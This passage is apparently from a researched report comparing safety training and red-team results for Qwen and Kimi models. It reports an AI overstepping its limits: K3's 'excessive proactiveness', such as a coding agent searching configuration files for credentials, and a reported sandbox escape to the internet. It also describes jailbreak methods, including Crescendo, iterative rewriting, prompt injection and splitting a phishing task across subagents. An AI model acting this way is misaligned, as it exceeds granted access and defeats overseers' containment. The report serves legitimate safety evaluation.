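A filter that waits for the whole answer may act after the user has read it, as DeepSeek's system can when it retracts an exchange. The second version of Qwen3Guard, called Stream, avoids this by classifying each new token, so the service can stop an answer partway through a sentence.

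To train it, Alibaba needed to know where in an answer the harm begins. In the phishing page, the first lines of code might only set the title and the colours. The harm starts later, perhaps at the line that sends the customer's password to someone else. Alibaba located such points automatically in two steps:

1. For each token, it cut the answer off at that point and had several language models continue it. The token passed this step if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial.
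2. A large Qwen3 model then judged the text up to that token without guessing what might follow.

The first token that met both conditions marked the start of the harm. The second step is needed because a model may be likely to go on to write a phishing page when the text so far is only a page title. In use, Stream raises an alarm only when it flags two tokens in a row, which reduces false alarms from a single word.

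On average, Stream scored about two points below the version that reads the whole text. In 813 final answers where people had marked the first harmful sentence, Stream first raised an alarm within that sentence about 86% of the time. It had more difficulty with written-out reasoning, detecting the harm within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of the 569 examples that included it. A user could therefore read a short passage of harmful reasoning before the service cut it off, but probably much less than R1 users saw in the 2025 tests.

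### Retraining Qwen3-4B

Alibaba also used Qwen3Guard to provide part of the reward when it trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning. It called the resulting model Qwen3-4B-SafeRL.

The training prompts were harmful requests, some plain and some disguised, from WildJailbreak, a public collection. Alibaba generated eight answers to each prompt and dropped any prompt whose answers were all safe or all unsafe. That left 13,700 examples with written-out reasoning and 6,700 without.

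Alibaba first tried a reward based only on safety, which gave 1 point if the guard model judged both the reasoning and the answer safe, and 0 otherwise. A refusal almost always earns the point. A careful explanation of how to recognise a fake login page should earn it too, but the guard model may occasionally misjudge it. If the explanation passes 90% of the time and a refusal passes every time, the average rewards are 0.9 and 1, so training favours the refusal. The reward gives no points for helpfulness, so the model can learn to refuse almost everything.

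The second version, called the hybrid reward, adds a score for helpfulness, h, from another model:

- reward = min(−10, h) if the reasoning or the answer is unsafe
- reward = min(−5, h) if the answer is a refusal
- reward = h in all other cases

"Min" means the lower of the two numbers, so an unsafe answer scores at most −10, however helpful it is, and a refusal scores at most −5. The best score goes to a safe and helpful answer. The Qwen Team doesn't make clear whether "controversial" answers count as unsafe in this formula, as they did in the first.

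Suppose a user asks for the phishing page to use in a course on fraud for bank staff, and the model writes four answers. The helpfulness scores are invented.

| Answer | h | Safety-only reward | Hybrid reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working page that collects passwords | 4 | 0 | −10 |
| A one-line refusal | −2 | 1 | −5 |
| A lesson on the signs of a fake page | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| The same lesson, with working phishing code in the reasoning | 3 | 0 | −10 |

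The refusal and the lesson score the same under the safety-only reward, but the lesson scores much higher under the hybrid reward. The average hybrid reward is −5.5, so the refusal is still slightly above average, and training that compares answers within a group would make it a little more likely at first. Once the model usually writes the lesson, the refusal falls below average. For example, if three of four answers are lessons and one is a refusal, the average is 1 and the refusal scores six points below it.

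### What the retraining changed

Alibaba tested the models on 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts from WildJailbreak. It graded the answers with a large Qwen3 model and WildGuard, a guard model from other developers. It didn't use Qwen3Guard as a grader because reward hacking could have inflated the scores. All figures in the table are percentages.

| | Qwen3-4B | Safety-only reward | Hybrid reward |
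|---|---|---|---|
| **Without written-out reasoning** | | | |
| Safe, according to WildGuard | 64.7 | 100.0 | 98.1 |
| Safe, according to the Qwen3 judge | 47.5 | 99.7 | 86.5 |
| Refused | 12.9 | 96.6 | 5.3 |
| Mathematics (AIME25) | 19.1 | 19.5 | 18.2 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 26.4 | 25.8 | 27.7 |
| Science (GPQA) | 41.7 | 42.0 | 40.8 |
| **With written-out reasoning** | | | |
| Safe, according to WildGuard | 59.0 | 100.0 | 97.4 |
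| Safe, according to the Qwen3 judge | 43.8 | 99.7 | 83.4 |
| Refused | 6.5 | 95.2 | 6.2 |
| Mathematics (AIME25) | 65.6 | 66.3 | 63.5 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 48.4 | 46.7 | 47.5 |
| Science (GPQA) | 55.9 | 53.1 | 51.2 |

The first column describes a model that Alibaba had released in April 2025. Between 35% and 56% of its answers were unsafe, depending on the judge and the mode. The Qwen3 report contained no comparable figure.

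The hybrid reward cut the share of answers that WildGuard classified as unsafe to about 2–3%, with fewer refusals than before. The Qwen3 judge was much stricter and still classified 13.5% of answers as unsafe without reasoning and 16.6% with it. Alibaba's summary emphasises the WildGuard result. Neither judge is clearly right, but someone who downloads the model should expect more unsafe answers than the summary suggests. The training and test prompts came from the same collection, so the model may do worse against new kinds of jailbreak.

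The training reduced the model's ability only slightly when it answered without reasoning. With reasoning, its science score fell by 4.7 points and its mathematics score by 2.1, while its answers to general questions improved slightly in a separate comparison. Alibaba concludes that the model keeps its general capability, which is fair for most uses but overlooks the drop in science.

The refusal figures are harder to interpret, because Alibaba doesn't say which prompts they cover. No whole number of the 210 harmless prompts gives a rate of 5.3%, so the figures probably include harmful prompts. If so, SafeRL mostly answers harmful requests with safe information instead of refusing them, but the figures can't show how often it refuses harmless requests, such as a real question about training bank staff. The experiment also didn't test how much fine-tuning would undo the new behaviour.

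### The flagship models and the 2026 releases

Alibaba does not appear to have said that it used this method in its flagship models. The Qwen Team presents the method as one application of Qwen3Guard and reports results only for Qwen3-4B. The original Qwen3 flagships can't have used Qwen3Guard, because Alibaba made the guard model from finished Qwen3 models, but later flagships could have. The method needs only a guard model, a helpfulness model and a set of harmful prompts. Alibaba already had all three, so a lack of resources is unlikely to have prevented it from using the method.

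Alibaba promoted qualities other than safety when it released Qwen3.5 in February 2026. Its announcement called the efficiency of running the model a key focus and highlighted support for 201 languages. The model card for the largest open version compares it with American and Chinese rivals on web browsing, search, translation and image understanding.

The largest Qwen3.5 model also existed in two forms, one with open weights and one hosted. Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Plus (hosted 397B-A17B)* lists the hosted form as closed, although its name gives the same model size as the open weights. A safety claim about Qwen3.5 would therefore need to specify which form it covers.

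New versions then came almost monthly, from 3.5 to 3.6 to 3.7, according to BestHub's *Qwen 3.7 Max Preview Lands*. Alibaba had promised to red-team every release, which would have been demanding at that pace.

Alibaba's November statement that it trained Qwen4-Max against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks seems to be the most specific safety claim of the year. It goes beyond anything in the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 reports. Because the model is closed, outsiders can't test its trained-in refusals separately from any filter on the service. It is unclear whether the open Qwen4-35B-A3B, released a few weeks later, had the same training.

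### Outside tests of several Qwen versions

No published study seems to test Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and the 2026 models in the same way. Some studies compare two or three generations, but their results conflict.

*How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) has the best comparison for plain requests. It tests models of similar size on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The original Qwen-7B-Chat gave no unsafe answers, while Qwen2.5-7B answered unsafely 5.2% of the time and Qwen3-8B 1.0% of the time. If the test used all 520 AdvBench requests, Qwen2.5 failed on 27 and Qwen3 on five, too large a difference to be chance. Qwen3-8B's rate rose to 2.7% with reasoning switched on. In Alibaba's own test, Qwen3-4B was also less safe with reasoning on.

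These results call for some caution because Qwen3Guard judged the answers. Qwen3 models helped label the guard model's training data, so its standard for a safe answer may be close to theirs. Rates this low also leave little room for later versions to improve, and they don't measure how models respond to disguised requests.

Failure First, a commercial tester, found no evidence of a large safety gain from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 in 21,939 graded results from 33 models in the Qwen family. Its data at first seemed to show an attack success rate of 0% for Qwen3, but 75 of the 77 records behind that figure were API error messages, not refusals. It did find that Qwen3 gave more answers that complied only in part. Its summary gives little detail on the prompts, so it is weaker evidence than the AdvBench comparison.

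Qwen3.5 was easier to jailbreak than Qwen2.5 in *JailBound* (2026), a study of an automated attack that has access to the target model's internals, as anyone who downloads the model does. The table gives the average success rate for models of similar size in the attack's two settings.

| Qwen2.5 model | Attack success | Qwen3.5 model | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 50.6% | 9B | 63.4% |
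| 32B | 20.1% | 27B | 37.9% |
| 32B | 20.1% | 35B-A3B | 27.0% |

Size alone doesn't explain the pattern, since the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was far easier to attack (60.0%) than the 32-billion one. Results vary so much within one generation that three comparisons are not enough to establish that Alibaba's safety training got worse, though they are evidence against a clear improvement in its open-weight models.

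*aiXamine* (2026) ranks Qwen3.5 very differently. In its jailbreak tests, where higher is safer, four Qwen3.5 models scored between 98.6 and 99.2 out of 100. Claude-4.5 scored about the same, at 98.5, while GPT-5 scored 90.2 and DeepSeek-R1 only 51.8.

One of the attacks in that test was PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting a request until the target answers it. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model scored 98 out of 100 against it, which implies about 2% of attacks worked. *SafeRI* (2026) used PAIR on the same model with HarmBench requests, and the attack worked about 20% of the time on the first attempt and about 25% within ten attempts. A safeguard added in the study barely changed those rates.

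A stronger attacking model, a stricter judge or harder requests could each explain part of the gap between 2% and 25%. A near-perfect score can also result from a technical fault, because a grader may count an empty or interrupted answer as safe. *aiXamine* shows no sign of this, but it can happen easily, as it did with the false 0% for Qwen3. Until someone runs both versions of the test on the same answers, the near-perfect score is a poor reason to run Qwen3.5 without a guard model.

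## Moonshot's Kimi K2 family

Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K2, published in July 2025, includes a table of red-team results, which DeepSeek's first R1 preprint and Alibaba's Qwen3 report both lacked. It also describes how Moonshot trained K2 to resist jailbreaks. Moonshot does not appear to have repeated the red-team test for K2 Thinking or K2.5, so most of the evidence on those two models has to come from outsiders.

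### Jailbreaks in K2's training

Safety has its own place in K2's reinforcement learning. Bai, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi K2*, describe a set of harmful prompts that people wrote by hand to cover common risks such as violence, fraud and discrimination. Three language models then turn these into jailbreaks:

1. An attack model rewrites a prompt to get an unsafe answer, for example as role-play, a literary story or an academic discussion.
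2. A target model answers it.
3. A judge model applies a rubric written for the task and labels the attack a success or a failure.

The attack model revises its request over several attempts. If the target refuses to build a phishing page, it might next ask for the page as a prop in a novel, then as material for a course that teaches bank staff about fraud. DeepSeek never disclosed whether R1's safety training included disguised requests, so Moonshot's account is more informative on this point.

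Like DeepSeek's method for R1, Moonshot's compares each answer's reward, r, with the average for the same prompt. It uses a different formula, and training reduces the average of this quantity:

(r − average − τ × log(new probability / old probability))²

Here τ is a setting that limits how far the model moves in one step. Suppose, for example, that τ is 1 and that three of four answers to a prompt are safe and score 1, while the fourth contains a phishing page and scores 0. The average score is 0.75, so training pushes the probability of each safe answer towards about 1.28 times its old value and the probability of the phishing answer towards about 0.47 times its old value. As with R1, prompts whose answers are all safe provide no training signal, so it is useful to have an attack model that keeps finding new ways to disguise harmful requests.

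Moonshot doesn't report the number of prompts or the judge's error rate, and it lists no risks beyond the three examples. It describes the loop under verifiable rewards, so the judge's label presumably becomes the reward, but it doesn't explain how. It also doesn't mention harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

For open-ended tasks, K2 grades its own answers by comparing them in pairs against a set of rubrics. Moonshot lists safety among the preferences this method should teach, along with helpfulness, creativity, depth of reasoning and factuality. But none of the rubrics printed in *Kimi K2* concerns harm. The three core rubrics reward clarity and relevance, fluent conversation, and an objective tone without flattery. Two more rules penalise opening compliments and sentences that explain why the answer is good. Moonshot's staff also wrote unpublished rubrics for particular kinds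 of instruction, and these may cover safety.

The published rubrics could even slightly discourage caution. Moonshot acknowledges that they penalise disclaimers and hedging, and that K2 may therefore overstate its certainty. This matters more for medical or legal advice than for phishing. Two other parts of the training encourage honesty. One check flags false claims to have followed an instruction, and a separate judge model flags factual claims that the material given to K2 doesn't support.

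### How Moonshot built the red-team test

Moonshot generated its test prompts with Promptfoo, the same software whose maker later tested R1-0528. Promptfoo calls each type of harm a plugin and each method of attack a strategy. Moonshot used 47 plugins in five groups:

| Group | Plugins | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9 | Hate speech, self-harm, radicalisation |
| Criminal | 11 | Cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, copyright violations |
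| Misinformation | 11 | Disinformation, unsafe practices, endorsing a competitor |
| Privacy | 5 | Revealing personal data from a database |
| Security | 11 | Malicious code, HarmBench requests, extracting the system prompt |

The groups mix serious and minor failures. For example, a chatbot fails a misinformation test if it recommends a rival's product, and helping with a chemical weapon counts no more than violating copyright.

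Moonshot combined every plugin with every strategy. "Basic" sends the request unchanged. Base64 encodes it as a string of letters and numbers, and prompt injection adds text meant to override the model's instructions. The iterative jailbreak keeps rewriting the request, much as PAIR does. Crescendo spreads the attack over a conversation. It might start by asking what makes a bank's login page look trustworthy, move on to a sample layout, and then ask for a form that stores the passwords.

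For each combination, Moonshot generated three prompts, or six where the plugin worked in both English and Chinese. People reviewed the answers over several rounds, and one reviewer handled all the cases in each test set.

In the safety test, Moonshot compared K2 with DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, all Chinese open-weight models. It left out Claude, GPT-4.1 and Gemini, though it compared K2's coding and reasoning with theirs in the same report. Moonshot doesn't say whether it ran the other models itself or used hosted services, where a filter could have raised their scores.

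### K2's pass rates

The table shows the percentage of K2's answers that passed, so higher is safer.

| Group | Basic | Base64 | Prompt injection | Iterative jailbreak | Crescendo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 98.0 | 100 | 93.1 | 92.2 | 64.7 |
| Criminal | 100 | 97.0 | 75.8 | 57.6 | 56.1 |
| Misinformation | 97.3 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 64.0 | 85.7 |
| Privacy | 100 | 100 | 88.3 | 76.7 | 96.7 |
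| Security | 77.8 | 82.9 | 87.8 | 43.9 | 68.3 |

K2 passed every test of criminal requests when they were made plainly, but failed more than 40% of the tests when they used an iterative jailbreak or Crescendo. A single refusal of the phishing request would therefore reveal little about what a persistent user could get.

Moonshot gives no overall scores. A simple average of the five groups gives these:

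| Strategy | K2 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 94.6 | 91.6 | 91.5 | 96.5 |
| Base64 | 95.7 | 90.6 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| Prompt injection | 88.7 | 94.8 | 84.9 | 93.4 |
| Iterative jailbreak | 66.9 | 60.6 | 63.9 | 74.4 |
| Crescendo | 74.3 | 68.0 | 75.3 | 83.5 |
| All five | 84.0 | 81.1 | 80.9 | 89.1 |

Qwen3 did best overall, and K2 came second, slightly ahead of the two DeepSeek models. In its commentary, Moonshot highlights one of K2's best results, 92.2% for harmful content under iterative jailbreaks. Qwen3 scored 74.5% on the same test, and the DeepSeek models scored lower. Moonshot says K2 achieved this without being optimised for specific evaluation scenarios.

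That claim needs some qualification, because Moonshot had trained K2 against an attack model that iteratively rewrites prompts, much as the iterative jailbreak does. K2's stronger result under that jailbreak may simply reflect this training. Its weaker result under Crescendo, where it tied with V3 for last place on harmful content, would fit this explanation if the training attacks were mostly single prompts. The other groups fit it less well, because K2 tied for last under iterative jailbreaks on security and was clearly last on privacy.

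### What the automated test can and can't show

Moonshot describes the evaluation as comprehensive, and it covers many kinds of harm, but it tests each with very few prompts. The percentages for criminal requests under the harder attacks all correspond to whole numbers out of 66, which would be the total for 11 plugins with six prompts each. K2 therefore passed 38 of 66 iterative jailbreaks, Qwen3 passed 35, R1 passed 17 and V3 passed 14.

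With 66 prompts, the margin of error on K2's 57.6% is about plus or minus 12 points. K2's lead over the DeepSeek models is too large to be chance, but its lead over Qwen3 could be. The single plugin for chemical and biological weapons contributed at most six prompts per strategy, and Moonshot doesn't report its results separately. Even if K2 passed all six, its true failure rate could be 30%, since a model with that failure rate would pass six out of six about 12% of the time (0.7⁶).

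A model can also pass without resisting the attack. Moonshot points out that some prompts lose their meaning after several rounds of rewriting. If the phishing request has turned into a vague question about web design, a helpful answer is harmless and counts as a pass. The Base64 scores may also be high because the models didn't decode the text properly.

In an adaptive attack, the attacker reacts to what each model writes, so K2 and Qwen3 face different prompts by the end. This is realistic, because real attackers adapt too, but the difference in prompts adds noise to a comparison based on so few cases.

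Using the same software doesn't make two tests comparable. In Promptfoo's report, R1-0528 failed about 60% of probes, whereas R1 passed about 81% in Moonshot's averages. The two tests used different model versions, plugins and grading, any of which could explain much of the gap.

The largest omission is safety testing of K2 as an agent. Moonshot built K2 for agent work and trained it on tasks involving more than 20,000 synthetic tools and over 3,000 real ones, but tested its safety mainly as a chatbot. Moonshot says that plugins that test for misuse of APIs or outside tools are better suited to agents and may have limited relevance for "base LLMs". They would have been relevant to K2, given its purpose. The report includes no agent hijacking test and no count of the harmless requests K2 refused.

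### SPLX's 1.55%

The security company SPLX published a far worse result in the same month. SplxAI's *We Broke Kimi K2, the New Open Model, in Minutes* (2025) gives K2 a security score of 1.55% and a safety score of 4.47%. SPLX ran three tests on K2 and Claude Sonnet 4, varying the system prompt, the standing instructions that a business places before every conversation. The first test had no system prompt, and the second used instructions typical of a commercial software service. For the third, SPLX's Prompt Hardening tool rewrote the instructions in light of earlier failures and added safety rules and content filters.

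| System prompt | K2 security | K2 safety | Claude security | Claude safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.55 | 4.47 | 34.63 | 39.72 |
| Basic | 44.56 | 65.08 | 67.98 | 99.20 |
| Hardened | 59.52 | 82.70 | 83.69 | 98.77 |

SPLX sells red-teaming and the hardening tool, and its post is partly an advertisement. By its own figures, though, the ordinary system prompt produced about three quarters of K2's total improvement. The tool added 15 points to K2's security score and 18 to its safety score. It made almost no difference to Claude's safety score, which was already 99%.

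One of the post's main claims also contradicts its table. SPLX writes that Claude without any prompt outperformed K2's hardened safety baseline, but the table shows 39.72% for Claude and 82.70% for the hardened K2. Without a system prompt, both models scored 0% on a third measure, "business alignment", which is unsurprising because neither had been told what business it was working for.

K2's 4.47% can't be compared with the 98% it scored on plain harmful prompts in Moonshot's test. SPLX doesn't publish the number of attacks, their wording or the rule for scoring them. Claude's low score without a prompt suggests the attacks were hard or the scoring strict. Repeated attempts at each request could also have lowered the scores. The published failures range from instructions for an explosive to the word "Idiot", so a low score doesn't necessarily mean most answers were dangerous.

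The comparison within SPLX's test is more useful. With the basic prompt, K2's safety score was 34 points below Claude's, which is relevant to a company choosing a model for a customer service chatbot. The results without a system prompt matter more for deliberate misuse, because someone who downloads K2 under its permissive licence to misuse it writes the system prompt themselves and has no reason to add safety rules.

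### K2 Thinking

K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, writes out its reasoning. Moonshot says it can make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row while keeping to its goal. Moonshot does not appear to have written a separate technical report for it. The European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2* entry, which covers K2 Thinking, lists the July report as the relevant preprint. The model card mostly reports reasoning, search and coding benchmarks, and seems to include no safety results.

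The July pass rates can't replace a new test of K2 Thinking. Moonshot measured them on a model that doesn't write out its reasoning, and further post-training can make a model refuse more or less often, as the differences between DeepSeek's V3 and R1 suggest. K2 Thinking's visible reasoning might also contain harmful material that the final answer leaves out, as happened with R1.

CAISI evaluated K2 Thinking in the month of its release and published results on its capabilities and political censorship. The results include no tests of refusals, jailbreaks or agent hijacking, although CAISI had published such tests of DeepSeek's models less than two months earlier. CAISI found K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Both models scored 40% on Cybench. On CVE-Bench, another cybersecurity benchmark, K2 Thinking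 scored 50.5%, compared with 36.7% for V3.1 and 42.2% for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss.

These figures show that K2 Thinking could do some offensive cyber work, but they do not measure how often it would agree to do that work for a criminal.

CAISI's censorship test measured how often a model's answers matched Chinese Communist Party talking points. K2 Thinking matched about 26% of them in Chinese, similar to R1-0528, but 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Refusals of harmful requests may not vary by language in the same way, but the result is a reason to report safety scores separately for each language. Moonshot didn't do this in July, when it combined English and Chinese prompts.

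CAISI also found that few people had adopted the model. A month after release, its Hugging Face downloads were 10% of R1's at the same stage and less than 5% of gpt-oss's. Low adoption limited the immediate harm from any weakness in the model's refusals, though the weights remain available.

### K2.5

Moonshot published *Kimi K2.5*, its technical report for K2.5, in February 2026. The report's account of post-training omits the loop of attack, target and judge models that the K2 report described. Moonshot fine-tuned K2.5 on answers written by K2, K2 Thinking and in-house expert models. It then used reinforcement learning, with rule-based rewards for tasks that have a checkable result and models that grade answers for everything else. The report lists the qualities those graders look for: helpfulness, readiness to respond, relevance, the right level of detail, attractive output and strict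 instruction following. The list doesn't include harmlessness, whereas the K2 report at least named safety as a goal.

This doesn't prove that Moonshot stopped training its models to refuse. The list only gives examples, and Moonshot says it followed K2's fine-tuning process. If the prompts included harmful requests, K2.5 could have learned to refuse by imitating K2's refusals. But it probably didn't start with those refusals, because Moonshot trained it from a K2 checkpoint taken near the end of pre-training, before any refusal training.

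The main evaluation covers reasoning, coding, agent work, images, video and computer use, but has no safety category. It includes CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities in real software from a general description. K2.5 scored 41.3, against 50.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 17.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2. This skill is useful to attackers as well as defenders, and Moonshot reported no measure of when the model would decline to use it.

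K2.5 also added features that the July test could not have covered. The K2 models handled only text, while K2.5 also accepts images (Willison, 2026, *Kimi K2.5*). An attacker can therefore put a harmful request or a hidden instruction for an agent inside an image.

K2.5 can also work as an "agent swarm", in which one model divides a job among several subagents. A phishing project might become three tasks: copy a page's design, write a form, and store what users enter. Each could look harmless to the subagent that receives it. Moonshot trained the coordinating model with rewards for creating subagents, for finished subtasks and for the quality of the overall result, and describes no reward for turning down a harmful job. It is an open question whether splitting a task gets around K2.5's refusals in practice, though testing this would take fairly little work.

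In April 2026, *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* covered much of what Moonshot had left out. It examines weapons-related misuse, cyberattacks, misalignment, political censorship, bias and harmlessness. Most of these subjects have no good K2 baseline. Moonshot's July test included a handful of prompts on chemical and biological weapons, within a much larger group about crime, and none on whether K2 would act against its user's wishes.

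### Did the family become safer?

No published test gives K2, K2 Thinking and K2.5 the same requests, so it isn't possible to say whether Moonshot's guardrails improved or got worse between July 2025 and early 2026. A higher score for a later model on a different test would not show an improvement over the 4.47% that SPLX reported for K2. CAISI's results don't allow a comparison either, because CAISI didn't include the original K2 even in its capability tests.

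The change in disclosure is easier to establish. For K2, Moonshot described a method and published 25 pass rates. The main materials for its two successors contain no visible safety results, although the models gained reasoning, vision and longer agent work. Moonshot could have added some when Bai and colleagues revised the K2 report on 3 February 2026, the day after the K2.5 report, but they left the safety results unchanged. Moonshot had not signed the December 2024 commitments, so it had not promised to red-team each release or to be open about the risks.

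Anyone with enough computing power could still make the missing comparison, because Promptfoo and the weights of all three models are public. The tester would need to use the same prompts, attack model and graders for each version, and many more prompts than Moonshot used. With 66 criminal prompts per model, the score would have to rise from K2's 57.6% to roughly 74% before the difference clearly exceeded chance.

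## Kimi K3, K3.1 Pro and the removal of cyber training data

There is much better evidence on one kind of misuse, hacking, for Moonshot's next generation of models. Two governments measured Kimi K3's hacking skill in July 2026. In October, Moonshot announced that it had removed cyber material from the training data of K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, to make the model less able to carry out an attack, however the user words the request.

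### What Moonshot disclosed about K3

Moonshot launched K3 on its own services on 16 July 2026. In its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), the company calls K3 the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters and promises to release the weights by 27 July. A technical report came out with the weights, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). NVIDIA notes on its K3 page that Moonshot's model card doesn't identify the pre-training datasets or explain how the company collected and labelled them. Outsiders therefore have little idea how much security material K3's training data contained.

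Moonshot did warn users about one behaviour in K3, which it calls "excessive proactiveness", according to the security company Penligent. Because Moonshot trained K3 for long, difficult tasks, the model may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when an instruction is ambiguous or a minor problem comes up. Moonshot recommends writing explicit limits into the system prompt. Penligent gives the example of a coding agent that hits a login error and searches the computer's configuration files for credentials. Fangcun later found a similar trait in DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, and an explicit instruction nearly removed the problem in the shutdown test.

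### How well K3 can hack

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. People deciding whether to download K3 could read it first, which was not possible with Concordia's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The institutes used two tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether a model can build a working attack from each of 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. A model gets partial credit for progress. It must first reach the faulty code and make it crash. Then it must read and write memory it shouldn't have access to, take control of the order in which the program runs its instructions, and finally run code of its own choosing. This last stage, arbitrary code execution, lets an attacker take over the target.

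The second test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network with about 20 computers and a 32-step route through it that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The exact ExploitBench scores in the table come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. GLM-5.2 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking before K3.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
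|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Arbitrary code execution, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through the network, out of 32 steps | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 could therefore do some of the work of building an exploit, but it never finished one. Zero successes in 41 tasks is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7%.

On the simulated network, K3 completed the whole route in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models managed six and seven. With so few attempts, K3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If it is 10%, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The attempts are also fairly cheap. Prices in Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* imply that K3 cost about $3 per million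 input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At those prices, an attempt that used the full allowance of 100 million tokens would cost between $300 and $1,500.

Real networks would be harder to attack than the simulation, which has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route that its designers built in. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. They call the whole assessment preliminary, and K3's overall cyber rating is based on ExploitBench alone because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited what they could run.

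### Ability and willingness

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work, so its 32.2% score reflects what it could do. UK AISI and CAISI report no refusal rate and tested only attack tasks for agents, so their results don't show how K3 would answer a plain request for a phishing page.

The institutes tested the closed US models with their system-level safeguards switched off, to measure the most those models could do. The public gets versions with the safeguards on, so the comparison ranks the models by skill but provides very little evidence about which one would give a criminal more help.

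A more capable model can be less useful to a criminal if it refuses most requests. Suppose a closed model can solve 76% of exploit tasks, but its safeguards let through only 5% of such requests (an invented figure). A criminal would get a solution about 4% of the time. A model that solves 32% and never refuses would provide one eight times as often, although it would still fail on the hardest tasks. A skilled attacker would look for ways around the closed model's safeguards, which would narrow the gap, but the developer could detect repeated attempts and close the account.

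The institutes probably used a hosted version of K3, because the weights were not yet public when they published, but it is unclear whether their requests passed through Moonshot's own filter. In August, *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested K3 through Moonshot's service with a filter active, and also ran the official weights on another company's servers without one. DeepSeek made the same comparison for R1, but Agarwal had K3 reason before answering only in the test with the filter, so any difference in the results could come from either the reasoning or the filter.

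### The sandbox incident

In August 2026, Frontier Security, an American cybersecurity research company, claimed that K3 had escaped from a sandbox belonging to UK AISI. The Straits Times' *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*, a Bloomberg report, doesn't make clear whether Frontier Security or UK AISI ran the test. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox*, an incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, places the tests in the UK and attributes the escape to a configuration flaw that K3 exploited to reach the internet.

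K3 did not try to break into other organisations' websites, and there was no direct harm. The incident was therefore milder than those Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reported in the preceding weeks, in which American models also hacked outside systems. Neither Moonshot nor UK AISI had commented when Bloomberg published its report.

Yaron Singer, Frontier Security's chief executive, told Bloomberg that K3 lacked guardrails and that this "makes this a very good hacking model". UK AISI's and CAISI's findings support his claim about guardrails. But a model that will hack because it lacks guardrails is not necessarily good at hacking, and K3 was much less skilled than the leading American models. The escape is weak evidence of unusual ability because it also depended on a badly configured sandbox.

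### What Moonshot removed from K3.1 Pro

Three months after K3, Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, a model with much more post-training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a post-trained version of K3 and says the company ran reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. Moonshot put the model on its own services first and published the weights in early November.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the fullest account of the announcement's section on cybersecurity. Moonshot found that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities as post-training grew, and traced this to security content in the mid-training data and security tasks among the reinforcement learning environments. Mid-training is a stage between pre-training and post-training in which a developer continues training on a smaller, more carefully chosen body of text. Reinforcement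 learning environments are practice settings in which a model attempts a task and receives a score. Moonshot removed the security material from both and kept the general coding tasks.

Maier writes that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose, which is a generous reading. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* mentions vulnerability-research tasks among the removed environments. A reinforcement learning task needs a goal and a way to score success, so somebody must have built or chosen those tasks, perhaps as part of a large collection of programming exercises that nobody had sorted by risk.

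The removal also seems to have left much of K3's earlier training unchanged. Accounts of it mention mid-training and reinforcement learning but not pre-training, which uses far more text and would normally include manuals, security blogs and published exploit code. It is also unclear which version of K3 Moonshot started from. If Moonshot went back to a version from before mid-training, it could leave the security content out entirely. If it added another round of training to the finished K3, anything K3 had already learned from such content would still be in the weights.

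The announcement came eight days after China's draft export controls on malware-generating AI, probably too soon for the draft to have prompted the change.

### What the drop from 90.5% to 81.0% means

Moonshot measured the effect on an internal benchmark, which Metro Libre identifies as xdev-bench-hard. It covers recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript on servers. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has to achieve arbitrary code execution with the software's usual protections on. A version trained with the cyber data left in solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81.0%.

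The released model therefore solved about a tenth fewer tasks and failed twice as many (19.0% instead of 9.5%). The first comparison is more relevant to a defender, because an attacker needs only one working exploit.

Allowing three attempts hides part of the effect. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the success rate on a single attempt, p, would satisfy

1 − (1 − p)³ = share of tasks solved

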